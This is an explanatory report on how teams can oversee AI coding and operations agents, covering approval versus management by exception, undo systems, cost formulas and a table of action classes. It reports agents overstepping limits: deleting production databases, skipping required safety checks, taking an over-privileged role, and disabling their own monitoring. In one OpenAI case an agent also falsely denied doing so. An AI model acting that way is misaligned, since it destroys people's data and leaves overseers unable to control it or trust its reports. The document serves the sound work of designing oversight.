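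In 11 test tasks, a routine command, such as a code formatter, secretly destroyed files. Ordinary Claude Code let the damage happen in ten and prompted the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the damage in the other three, including one where a deployment script deleted the source code. The real files were still intact, however, and a user could have rejected the changes. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%) and needed 0.4 user decisions per task instead of 0.9. Codex also needed 0.4.

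The destructive tasks used projects of only 10 to 41 lines, where a missing file is easy to spot. An agent or a person might overlook the same deletion among thousands of legitimate changes. No person reviewed the staged changes, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the three remaining mistakes a user would catch. YoloFS protects only files, so it would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was on another company's servers.

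### Messages, payments and leaked secrets

Actions outside the computer differ in how far anyone can reverse them. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort them by whether software can undo them and whether it can delay them:

| Degree of reversibility | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Writing to a database | Acts at once and reverses the action if the job fails |
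| Reversible at a cost | Booking a hotel that charges for cancellation | The same, but the fee is lost |
| Easy to hold back | Writing a local file | Waits until the whole job is ready |
| Irreversible | Sending an email or transferring money | Waits until the whole job is ready, because there is no way back |

Suppose an agent books a hotel, emails the customer a confirmation and then fails to book the flight. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's state would leave the hotel booked and the email sent. Atomix would cancel the hotel and discard the email, which it would still be holding. In a test, it held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. But somebody has to classify each tool correctly, and Atomix doesn't check whether an email's contents are right.

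*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole job. In its example, an agent investigates an outage, reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to the team's chat. Each step looks reasonable, but together they may leak the key. Cordon keeps file changes in a separate copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, records which results each message draws on, and releases everything only if the combined job complies with the policy. In a test, it stopped all 45 risky jobs, while defences modelled on existing tools stopped 14. All 45 violated a policy, so the test doesn't show what happens when a harmful message breaks no rule.

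Once a message has been sent, the sender can only correct it. A company can replace a leaked key, but it can't make its customers' leaked addresses private again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, notes that payments and messages often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't control the systems that receive them. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any form of rollback. Actions that can't be undone need approval first, and an outbox at least lets the supervisor read the finished message before she decides.

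### Deleting one directory

Suppose the engineer's laptop is running out of space and her agent proposes to delete a directory called `reports`, which contains 60 files. The right regime depends on where the directory is:

| Protection | What she can get back | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | Nothing | Consent |
| Git, with five files edited since the last commit | 55 files in full and older versions of five | Consent, unless the agent commits the edits first |
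| A snapshot taken just before the deletion | All 60 files | Exception |

Without a backup, the deletion is final within a second or so, but if she uses git, she would lose only her recent edits. A simple program could check for uncommitted or ignored files, let the deletion proceed if there are none, and otherwise ask her.

With a snapshot, the agent can proceed and then report what it deleted. Deleting the snapshot should still require her consent, as should removing any other safeguard. The command is the same in all three cases, so a standing rule based only on the command isn't enough to determine the right regime.

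### When undo is not enough

Some reversible actions still need approval, because undo works only if someone discovers the mistake before the undo period ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour undo period ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before the engineer returns to work at 9 a.m. on Monday. PocketOS noticed its loss quickly because its customers used the data every day, but an old archive could be gone for months before anyone notices.

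In the study of 290 reports, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10%, and never in 8%, counting only cases where this was known. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people can't report harm they haven't noticed.

The longer a mistake lasts, the more other people's work comes to depend on it. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) give the example of an administrator who misconfigures an email server's spam filter. Restoring yesterday's backup removes the error but also loses all mail that has arrived since. They therefore built a system that records users' requests, rewinds the server, lets the administrator fix the fault and then replays the requests. The replay can still confuse users, because a message they have already read may disappear when the corrected filter blocks it.

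The engineer would face the same problem if she restored the 2 a.m. backup of her customer database at 1 p.m., because she would lose 11 hours of address changes. After PocketOS restored the old copy, its database was also missing some newer customers, but the payment company was still charging them.

Restoring files also takes time, so approval can be worthwhile even when undo is available. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake and rebuilding the lost files takes 100 hours. Without undo, each deletion loses an average of six minutes. A prompt that takes 30 seconds to answer and catches half of the mistakes saves an average of three minutes of rebuilding, so the agent should ask.

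Now suppose there is an undo that takes three hours and fails one time in 20. The expected loss per deletion falls to:

0.001 × (3 hours + 0.05 × 100 hours) = 0.008 hours, or about 29 seconds

The prompt would save about 14 seconds but take 30, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If 20 people can't work during those three hours, however, the restoration takes up 60 hours of work instead of three, and the expected loss rises to nearly four minutes. The prompt would then save about two minutes, so the agent should go back to asking, even though the deletion is no harder to reverse than before.

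## Operations agents in production

A mistake in production usually disrupts more than one person's work, because an operations agent that restarts a service or changes a database is acting on a system customers are using. The agent often acts during an outage, when waiting for approval can also do harm by prolonging the outage.

Suppose the engineer's company runs an online shop on six servers. At 3 a.m. a third of checkouts start to fail, which costs £300 a minute. An operations agent finds the likely cause in four minutes and proposes a repair. That speed is realistic. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, its agent took four minutes to trace a rise in errors to a recent code deployment. If the person on call then needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and read the proposal, waiting for approval costs £4,500.

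A hasty repair can also widen the failure. The six servers are each running at 60% of capacity. If the agent takes one out of service, the other five rise to 72%, and if it takes out two, the other four rise to 90%. If it takes out a third, the remaining three would need to run at 120%, so they would fail too and the whole shop would go down, even though the third command looks no more dangerous than the first.

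### What the products do without asking

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and repairs services that run on the Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, in Review mode the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards.

The agent starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan and scheduled task starts in Autonomous mode, and the agent-wide setting applies only to plans and tasks without their own setting. Microsoft nevertheless recommends Review for production incidents. Another default limits the risk. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, a new agent has read-only access until somebody gives it permission to make changes. A team that gives this permission and leaves its response plan on the default mode has put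 its production repairs under management by exception, perhaps without realising it.

Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and post chat messages without approval. Administrators can write standing rules to allow, ask about or deny particular tools, but according to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, the agent automatically approves tool calls covered by "ask" rules in Autonomous mode. Any user can add an "allow" rule for one conversation, which takes priority over an "ask" rule. An engineer who wants a person to see every deployment therefore has to check the mode as well as the rule.

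*Execute mitigations* describes an alert at 3:47 a.m., "while you sleep". Memory use has been climbing for two hours, there has been no recent deployment, and a restart fixed a similar problem in January. The agent proposes another restart, but in Review mode an administrator has to be awake to approve it.

Microsoft suggests starting an agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the actions the team consistently approves. This is a sensible way to learn what the agent does, but a weak test of safety. If the agent proposes 40 restarts and all of them are right, its true error rate could still be as high as 7%. The team may also approve consistently because people have stopped reading the proposals. The team would learn more by checking how each restart turned out and by testing the agent on a few planted faults that a restart is the wrong way to fix.

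AWS has been more cautious with its Ops Agent, formerly called DevOps Agent. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent gained the ability to change customers' resources on 25 August 2026, and the feature is off by default. AWS says that once a customer turns it on, the agent proposes "the exact operation, target resource, and rollback steps" and runs nothing until a person approves.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested how this works. The agent's standard role allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials, but for each approved action, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation on that resource. The agent also refuses some actions even after approval, including deleting resources and changing the limits on its own permissions.

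Takayama then broke a demonstration system in two ways. When a network route was missing, the agent found the fault, asked for approval and restored the route. When Takayama removed the firewall rule that let an application reach its database, the agent planned the correct repair but couldn't carry it out, because the operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. In a real outage, somebody would have had to make that change by hand.

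| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs and settings | Runs without asking | Runs without asking |
| Changing infrastructure | Waits in Review mode, runs at once in Autonomous mode | Waits for approval every time |
| Default for changes | No permission to make them; response plans start in Autonomous mode | Off |
| Deleting resources | Refuses | Refuses, even with approval |

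An operator who approved a whole repair plan at once would have no evidence of how the early steps went when approving the later ones. In December 2026, AWS added documentation for running plans one stage at a time, with instructions for stopping a plan and rolling back its changes, according to its *Document history*. Running a plan this way gives the operator a checkpoint between stages.

A third design, from the database company PostgresAI, lets the reviewer see a change's effects before approving it. One model, the Analyst, investigates a problem, drafts a change and tests it on a copy of the database. Another, the Auditor, examines the request and the measurements from the copy, then approves the change, rejects it or sends it back. Only a conventional program, the Actor, can write to the real database. *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) reports that models acting alone broke live database clusters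 13 times, and that dividing the work this way blocked 12 of the 13 harms while approving 99.7% of safe changes. PostgresAI tested its own design, and with only 13 cases the true catch rate could be from about 64% to nearly 100%. Still, a test on a copy would have shown the engineer who approved `make test` that customer records would disappear.

### Releases that reverse themselves

Software teams used management by exception for production changes long before they had agents. In a staged deployment, a new version goes to a small share of users first, and a monitor compares its behaviour with the old version's. The release continues to the next stage unless the measurements go outside set limits, in which case software switches the users back. AWS describes using its agent at deployment time to check that the rules for who gets the new version match the rollout plan.

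Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests a minute. The old version fails on 0.1% of them and the new one on 2%. If the new version gets 5% of the traffic for ten minutes, it handles 5,000 requests and fails on about 100. The old version would have failed on about five, so the monitor can easily detect the difference and reverse the release. If all the traffic had gone to the new version for those ten minutes, about 2,000 requests would have failed.

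The monitor replaces the supervisor here, and it can detect only faults that affect what it measures. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would probably not appear in the first 5,000. A version that saves only the first address of customers who have two might return no errors, in which case it would be released to everyone. Reversing the release would then restore the earlier program but wouldn't recover the lost addresses.

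A missing measurement should also stop the release. If the monitor crashes and the software treats missing data as healthy, every stage will proceed. Requiring fresh, favourable measurements before each stage prevents this, and is close to management by consent with software giving the consent.

Even with a good monitor, somebody has to decide before a release when to roll it back. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* (2023) describes a release that has made an application unstable while people are using it. Rolling back will interrupt those users, but waiting may hurt them anyway. The team will decide faster, and probably better, if it has already agreed on a threshold.

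AWS describes a system in which agents repair production faults. An alarm starts an investigation, one agent plans a repair, and a coding agent writes it and opens a pull request. Approving the pull request is the only human step, and deployment follows automatically. Because the reviewer approves only the code, whatever supervises the deployment has to catch the faults that the reviewer could not see in it.

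### Does outside approval make changes safer?

Many companies also require a manager or a committee, often called a change advisory board, to approve production changes. The best-known evidence on this comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now run by Google. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) draws on four years of its surveys, with over 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organisations.

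Respondents whose teams needed approval from an external body reported releasing less often, taking longer to get changes into production and restoring service more slowly, but their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes, such as database changes, was not correlated with performance. DORA's 2019 report, based on nearly 1,000 respondents, again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. Organisations that required it were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

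These are correlations in self-reported data. DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and referrals, so its samples overrepresent people already interested in these practices. A company may also create an approval board because it has suffered bad outages, in which case poor performance led to the board rather than resulting from it. The share of changes that fail counts a brief error the same as a lost database, so the surveys could easily miss a benefit that appears once in ten years.

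The result is still what one would expect from the experiments with pilots. A committee member who has never seen the code has little basis for predicting what it will do, even after a week's wait. A colleague who works on the same service is more likely to predict it correctly. DORA did not study people approving agents' actions, but its findings don't support sending every agent's change to a distant manager, and they suggest that a team can reserve approval for risky changes without slowing down much.

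Later DORA reports focus more on AI. In the 2023 report, teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance. In the 2024 report, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% drop in delivery stability. In the 2025 report, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, AI use was associated with faster but still less stable delivery. If agents produce more changes and a larger share of them fail, reviewers will have more to read and each review will matter more, so automatic tests and rollback will have to catch more of the faults.

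### Four cases from production

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. By his account, the agent deleted a production database with records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies after he had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. The agent then told him he couldn't roll the deletion back, but he tried anyway and it worked.

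Replit did not dispute this. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Lemkin had authorised the agent to build the application, but his freeze existed only in the conversation, like Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. If the software had enforced the freeze by requiring his approval, he would surely have refused, since he wanted no changes at all. Watching the agent would probably not have helped, because he learned of the deletion only afterwards. Replit mainly responded by separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent building an application can't reach the live data. It also introduced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

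The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 followed a similar course, except that the company's agent got into production with a token it had found. Crane writes that the agent afterwards produced "a written confession" listing the safety rules it had broken, so it went ahead despite having access to those rules. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone watching to veto it. An approval request might have worked, but only if it had named the production database, because deleting a storage volume can be reasonable when the task concerns a test system. Whoever was to blame for the powerful token, narrower access would have been more reliable protection, as it was for Replit.

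Microsoft uses the phrase "right authority, wrong action" for a failure of its own SRE agent that involved no stolen or excessive access. The agent had instructions to complete five safety checks before deallocating virtual machines, which shuts them down and releases their hardware. On one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent decided that the situation resembled an earlier one in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

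The agent's job was to deallocate machines, so it could not have worked with narrower access. Microsoft had an approval policy, but it didn't cover the path the action took. The simplest safeguard would have been a conventional program that runs the five checks and deallocates the machine only if all five succeed. A missing result would then have stopped the action, whatever the agent's memory contained. The decision to restart in Microsoft's 3:47 a.m. example was also based partly on a similar past incident, though current measurements also supported it. Microsoft's engineers now describe a stricter arrangement for production than Autonomous mode. Reads run freely, every change waits for a person to approve it, and the system blocks deletions.

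The cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 are harder to notice, because nothing visibly broke. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, the workplace chat program, and took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that an agent migrating a program had removed the program's monitoring to make it match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

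The repair and the migration were authorised, but nobody had asked either agent to weaken monitoring. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also reports that OpenAI has seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. OpenAI says this behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence but that it has no satisfying explanation yet.

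Any damage comes later, as it does when someone bypasses a safety trip in a process plant, and a supervisor who waits for an alarm will get no warning. Approval could have worked if the request had shown the actual change. Asking the agent was no substitute, because its denial was false.

Narrower access would have protected the security alerts more dependably, since an agent repairing something else has no need to edit them. In the migration, the monitoring was part of the program the agent was supposed to rewrite, so OpenAI could instead use a separate check that blocks any program from launching without its monitor. This check works whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or wanted to avoid being watched.

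### What automated review stopped at Anthropic

An automated reviewer can block harmful actions before they reach production. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of GPUs during training jobs. The reviewer blocked the commands. On another occasion, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, which the reviewer also blocked.

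A person watching the mass kill might have seen the first jobs fail, but couldn't have saved many of them. The excessive role would have caused no visible trouble until somebody misused it. Both cases suit review before the action. In the second, the reviewer could easily compare the words "read-only" with a role that can change everything.

Anthropic has also recorded agents attempting migrations on a production database. One of its examples of what the reviewer should block is an agent that retried a failed deployment with the safety check switched off. The company chose which cases to publish, so they don't establish how many others got through. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of overreach in testing.

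Some users therefore check an agent's production work themselves. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who normally relies on the automated reviewer. When a session touches production infrastructure or sends changes to live services, he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand. He weighs the time saved against "how catastrophic that would be" if the agent made a mistake.

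### The 3 a.m. outage

The engineer's team doesn't need to use the same oversight regime for the whole outage, because the agent may have to take several kinds of action and the harm from waiting changes as the outage goes on.

The agent first diagnoses the problem, which it can do without asking for approval, provided its queries don't add much load to a struggling database. It finds that a staged release reached two of the six servers at 3 a.m., and that every checkout on those two fails. The monitor didn't reverse the release because it checked for pages that failed to load, and the pages load normally.

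The agent can then drain the two servers, which means sending new customers to the other four. It can undo this within seconds, and the team has allowed it in advance to drain servers as long as the rest stay at or below 90% of capacity. Conventional software enforces this limit, so a mistaken diagnosis can't lead the agent to drain a third server. By 3:05 the failures have stopped. At ten failed orders a minute, 50 customers have had trouble, compared with 200 if the agent had waited 15 minutes for approval to drain the servers.

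The shop has stopped losing £300 a minute, and the person on call has time to think. Draining without approval was worth doing partly because it leaves time to get approval for every step that follows.

The next step is to roll the two idle servers back to the old version. If the new version didn't change the database's structure, the agent can proceed, since no customers are using those servers and the old version was working an hour ago. If the release included a migration that deleted a column, the old version may not run, so the agent should ask first.

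A restart would be pointless here because the servers would come back with the same faulty version. It might also erase memory contents that the engineer may want for finding the fault. If the problem is a slow memory leak, the agent could restart one server at a time without asking. The team should still limit the number of restarts, because restarting a leaking server every hour keeps the shop open but may hide the leak for weeks.

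If the main database stopped responding, failover would switch the shop to a standby copy. That copy runs 40 seconds behind, so at 30 orders a minute, the switch would lose about 20 recent orders. Failover would be more dangerous if the main database were still working and only the agent couldn't reach it, because both copies might then accept orders and someone would have to reconcile two conflicting sets of records.

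Suppose that such a mistake would cost £1 million, that the agent is wrong about the need for failover 5% of the time, and that a person would catch half of those errors. Approval then saves an average of:

0.05 × 0.5 × £1,000,000 = £25,000

When every checkout is failing, a 15-minute wait for approval costs £13,500. That is less than the expected loss from letting the agent switch databases on its own, so it should ask first. Dedicated failover software that first cuts off the old database might be wrong only 0.1% of the time. Approval would then save an expected £500, less than the wait costs, so the software should switch over automatically.

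The last job is to repair the data. The faulty version charged the 50 customers but didn't save their orders. Someone has to decide whether to refund them or recreate the orders, and a mistaken script could refund thousands of other people. No more customers are being affected now that the faulty servers are out of use, so the agent can prepare the list, rehearse the repair on a copy of the database and wait until nine in the morning, when the engineer can read the 50 names before approving anything.

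## Which regime for which class of action

At each step during the outage, the engineer's team weighed the harm from a mistaken repair against the harm from waiting. The team can make the same comparison for a whole class of actions before anybody is under pressure, and write the result into standing rules.

### Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of watching

Six quantities decide which regime is cheaper for a class:

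- p is the chance that an action is harmful.
- R is the loss left after any undo, including the time the undo takes.
- d is the approver's catch rate.
- s is the chance that a watcher stops a harmful action in time.
- k is the cost of asking and waiting, per action.
- m is the cost of watching, per action.

Under consent, the team pays k for every action and bears the loss from harmful actions that the approver misses, so the average cost is k + pR(1 − d). Under exception, it pays m and bears the loss from whatever the watcher fails to stop, which comes to m + pR(1 − s). Consent is therefore cheaper when:

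pR(d − s) > k − m

The left side is the extra harm that approval prevents, and the right side is the extra burden of approval compared with watching. If nobody watches, s and m are both zero, and approval is worthwhile only if pRd exceeds k. s is also zero when the action finishes before a watcher could notice, diagnose and stop it. The airline pilots who moved towards management by exception when time was short or the task was not critical were, in effect, responding to a high k or a low R.

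Here are two examples, with the engineer's time priced at £1 a minute. Every input is an assumption.

| | Editing a project file | Deleting a column in production |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1% | 1% |
| R | £2 | £50,000 |
| d | 50% | 50% |
| s | 30% | 0% |
| k | £0.33 | £30 |
| m | £0.05 | £1 |
| Extra harm prevented, pR(d − s) | £0.004 | £250 |
| Extra cost, k − m | £0.28 | £29 |
| Cheaper regime | Exception | Consent |

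Both results hold by a wide margin. Requiring approval for each edit would be worthwhile only if at least 70% of edits were harmful. Requiring approval for the deletion is worthwhile as long as the engineer catches at least 6% of bad deletions, so it would be worth asking even an engineer who caught about 14%, as Anthropic's testers did.

The deletion is still risky under consent. With a 50% catch rate, each deletion costs £280 on average, including £250 of damage that the approver fails to prevent. If a snapshot cut the remaining loss to £10,000, the total would fall to £80. Approval would still be worthwhile, since it would prevent £50 of harm for an extra £29, but the snapshot would save far more than a more careful approver could. If both regimes cost more than the job is worth, or more than having a person do it by hand, the team should forbid the agent to do it.

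The least certain number is usually p. A clean record, like the 40 correct restarts, only sets an upper limit on p, about 1.5% after 200 harmless edits and 22% after 12 harmless migrations. The team has the least evidence about the rare actions that could do the most damage, so for those it should assume a pessimistic p and base the decision on R. The formula also uses average losses, so if an action could cause a loss the company would not survive, that is a reason to require approval even when the formula narrowly favours exception.

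### Why a team should assign the classes together

Approvals draw on one person's attention, so a class of action that passes the test on its own may fail it when the same person also approves other classes. Suppose the engineer approves one production deletion a week, with the numbers above. Her team considers asking her to approve new dependencies too. These are packages of other people's code, and the agent adds 100 a week to the project. Assume that one in 1,000 is harmful, that a harmful one costs £1,000, that nobody watches, and that each prompt costs 33p to answer.

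If she catches half of the harmful packages, each dependency prompt prevents 50p of harm and costs 33p, so the team gains £17 a week. But if the extra 100 prompts lower her catch rate from 50% to 30%, her review of the deletion prevents £150 of harm instead of £250, and each dependency prompt prevents only 30p, less than it costs. The team is then £103 a week worse off than it would be without the dependency prompts.

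An automated reviewer doesn't use up the human reviewer's attention. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught 83% of overreach. If one catches the same share of harmful packages, it prevents about £83 of harm a week and leaves the human reviewer's catch rate for deletions at 50%.

The drop from 50% to 30% is a guess. Turan's fatigue model assumes such a decline, but in Yan's experiment people who saw fewer prompts did not catch more. A team can still use the ranking without knowing the exact decline. It can start by requiring approval for the class in which each prompt prevents the most harm, then add the next, and stop when adding a class would reduce protection in the others by more than it adds. If the team later finds that the approver is overloaded, it should remove the last class it added.

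### Twelve classes

A class needs to describe both the operation and what it affects. Yan labels tools by what they do, how sensitive their data is, and whether they affect other people, money or the physical world. If several rules match, the most restrictive one applies. The table below follows the same principle. Its regimes, from least to most restrictive, are exception, automated review, consent and forbidding the action. The table assumes a company like the engineer's, with version control, nightly backups and a sandbox. The assignments are judgments that another company might reasonably change.

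| Action class | Reversible? | Reach | Time to harm | Regime | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the repository | Nothing to reverse | The agent's session | None until data leaves | Exception | Frequent, and harmless alone |
| Reading secrets, such as passwords | No, though the company can replace them | Every system they open | Seconds | Forbid | A program outside the sandbox can use the secret for the agent |
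| Editing project files | Yes, with git | The project | Hours, until release | Exception | A person can review the changes before release |
| Running tests in a sandbox | Yes | The sandbox | None outside it | Exception | The sandbox limits the damage |
| Adding a dependency | Partly, since its installer may have run | The developer's computer, then customers | Seconds | Automated review | Too frequent for a person to check |
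| Pushing to a working branch | Yes, unless it overwrites history | Colleagues | Hours, until merged | Exception | Somebody reviews the branch before merging it |
| Publishing outside the organisation | No | Anyone | Seconds | Consent | A correction can't recall what people have read |
| Deploying to production | Usually | A few customers, then all | Minutes | Consent to start, then exception | Staged release and rollback limit the loss |
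| Deleting or migrating production data | Partly, from a backup | All customers | Seconds | Consent | Restoring is slow and loses newer changes |
| Protective rollback | Yes, if the database is unchanged | Servers already failing | Harm has begun | Exception, within fixed limits | Waiting prolongs the harm |
| Changing permissions | The setting, but not what somebody did with it | Whatever the permission opens | Seconds | Consent; forbid for the agent's own | It can weaken every other rule |
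| Disabling logs or alarms | The setting, but not the missing records | Any later fault | Unknown | Consent, with an end time | Nothing looks wrong afterwards |

A few of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees would be stricter about the working branch and would not let an agent perform any git operations on its own. GitHub's coding agent may push to a dedicated branch but not directly to the default one. This seems a reasonable compromise because the work stays separate until somebody merges it. However, if pushing to a branch automatically deploys it, the push belongs in the deployment row.

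Deletion is more contentious. One of the same interviewees had an agent ask to delete the whole C drive, and now prefers to delete things by hand. For production data, the regime in the table is that the agent prepares the deletion and waits for approval, because a person typing the command can also get it wrong, and the agent can do the tedious counting beforehand. A team whose approver can't interpret those counts would do better to forbid agents from deleting production data.

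Dayos, a business automation company, is stricter about production deployments. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, describes how Dayos assigned its internal IT requests to an agent after scoring each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments, security changes and permission changes.

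The question about realistic review is the most useful of the three, because severity and reversibility determine only R. If nobody can judge the request, d is low and a prompt achieves little. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licences, but the case study gives no error rates, so we can't tell whether its divisions are in the right places. The table allows production deployments because a staged release can limit a mistake to a few customers. A company without staged releases might well copy Dayos instead.

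In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%. Activities are broader than action classes, and most of the variation remained unexplained. Still, the results suggest that two engineers on the same team may protect the same database very differently if each chooses their own settings, so the team should adopt one set of rules for shared systems.

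### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives an easy version of this problem. A user asks an agent to install a security patch on all the company's devices and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs. The table handles this case because it classifies each action separately, rather than the request as a whole. Installing the patch counts as a deployment, and deleting the logs needs separate consent.

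A sequence of permitted actions is harder to classify than a single action. Suppose the engineer gives her agent read-only access to customer records to investigate a formatting bug. The agent reads 200 addresses, saves them in the project as test data and pushes its work to a branch that 40 outside contractors can read. The table allows both the edit and the push, but together they disclose customers' addresses to people outside the company.

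A simple fix is to treat every push, message or upload as publication outside the organisation once the agent has read customer data. Each one would then need consent for the rest of the session. This would catch the leak but also interrupt many harmless pushes. Cordon, the system that records which results each outgoing message draws on, would need fewer prompts because it could let through work that doesn't contain the addresses.

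Products have been slow to offer anything similar. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found eight academic papers that proposed attaching trust labels to data, tools or agents, but found no such labels in the 21 agent products they examined. They doubt that effort is the main obstacle, because the products hadn't adopted even the least demanding designs. People may find it easier to judge whether an action is risky than to think about how trust passes from one piece of data to another. The session rule requires less of them, since an administrator only has to mark the customer table once.

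### The same command on a different target

In August 2026, an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than an Australian gym allowed. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), it also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. Removing its own user would have been routine. Anyone who approved "change waiting-list entries" as a class of action, with the user's own bookings in mind, would also have approved removing other customers.

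Automatic classification doesn't necessarily solve this. Yan built a classifier that labels tools by action, using their names, descriptions and expected inputs. Its labels matched people's exactly for 69 of 100 unfamiliar tools, chosen partly because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, and included the right main action for 90. But it labels each tool once, without looking at individual calls, so a tool for removing people from a waiting list gets the same label whoever the agent removes.

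Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, partly addresses this. Its users can approve a shell command permanently, but it prompts them again if a later version looks suspicious. In IMDA's example, a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation, and the agent later adds an instruction that writes an unexpected file. This check relies on a change in the command's text, so it would not detect that `make test`, approved last week for a test database, now points to production because a setting changed elsewhere.

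When the software can't determine a command's target, the safe rule is to assume the most damaging target the command's credentials can reach. If the session has production credentials, `make test` counts as a possible deletion of production data and needs consent. Without those credentials, the worst the command can do is ruin a test copy, so it can run without consent. The engineer could avoid most of these prompts by keeping production credentials out of her ordinary sessions.

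### A night run with no supervisor

Suppose an agent starts a long job at 11 p.m. and at 11:20 reaches a step that needs an engineer's approval. If it waits until she arrives at 8 a.m., it loses eight hours and 40 minutes. The step should still need approval at night, because her absence makes it no safer. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable or when no approval policy covers it.

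She can reduce the delay without giving up consent. Before she leaves, she can tell the agent to postpone the steps that need her approval and work on something else. She can also approve one specific action in advance, such as deploying a named version to the test system between 2 and 3 a.m., much as a plant's permit covers one job in one place. Approving "any deployment tonight" would create a standing rule, which she should consider as carefully as any other.

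Some classes that run by exception during the day also need an extra safeguard at night. The agent might rent cloud servers for £40 an hour and forget to switch them off. During the day, she would notice within an hour and lose £40, but over nine hours at night she would lose £360. A £50 spending cap would limit the loss while nobody is watching. Edits to project files don't need an extra safeguard, because she can still review them in the morning before anything reaches a customer.

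### When waiting does the damage

In the checkout example, approval of a database failover saved £25,000 on average, and an outage that stopped every checkout cost £900 a minute, so approval is worth waiting for if the person on call will answer within about 27 minutes. The team might be tempted to write a rule telling the agent to ask for approval and switch over if nobody answers within 27 minutes.

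That rule counts money the team has already lost. At the 27th minute, the decision should depend on how much longer the answer will take. If the person on call is logging in and needs another five minutes, waiting costs £4,500 more and is still worth it. If her phone is dead and nobody will notice before 8 a.m., waiting from 3 a.m. costs £270,000, and switching over at once would have been better. So the rule should depend on whether anyone has acknowledged the alert. If the first person hasn't done so in five minutes, the software can call a second, and if nobody responds after another five, it can go ahead. This replaces consent with a veto window only when nobody is there to give consent.

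Something other than the agent, such as a monitor that counts failed checkouts, has to declare the emergency. If the agent could declare one, it could skip approval whenever waiting for it slowed the work, and an attacker could persuade it to do so. The exemption should cover only the protective actions that the team has listed. An outage does not justify letting the agent widen its own permissions or silence an alarm.

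### Classifying mechanisms instead of actions

Wang and colleagues sort the field by how people control agents, not by what the agents do. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026:

| Mechanism | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Approval during the run | 5 | 15 |
| Written rules | 13 | 14 |
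| Trust labels | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic checks against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

The survey argues that people are indispensable and cites the products as large-scale evidence. That evidence soon became outdated. Claude Code's automated reviewer checks actions against what the user asked for, and Anthropic made it the default four months after the survey's cut-off. A control's popularity was also weak evidence that it works, because people approve many dangerous commands.

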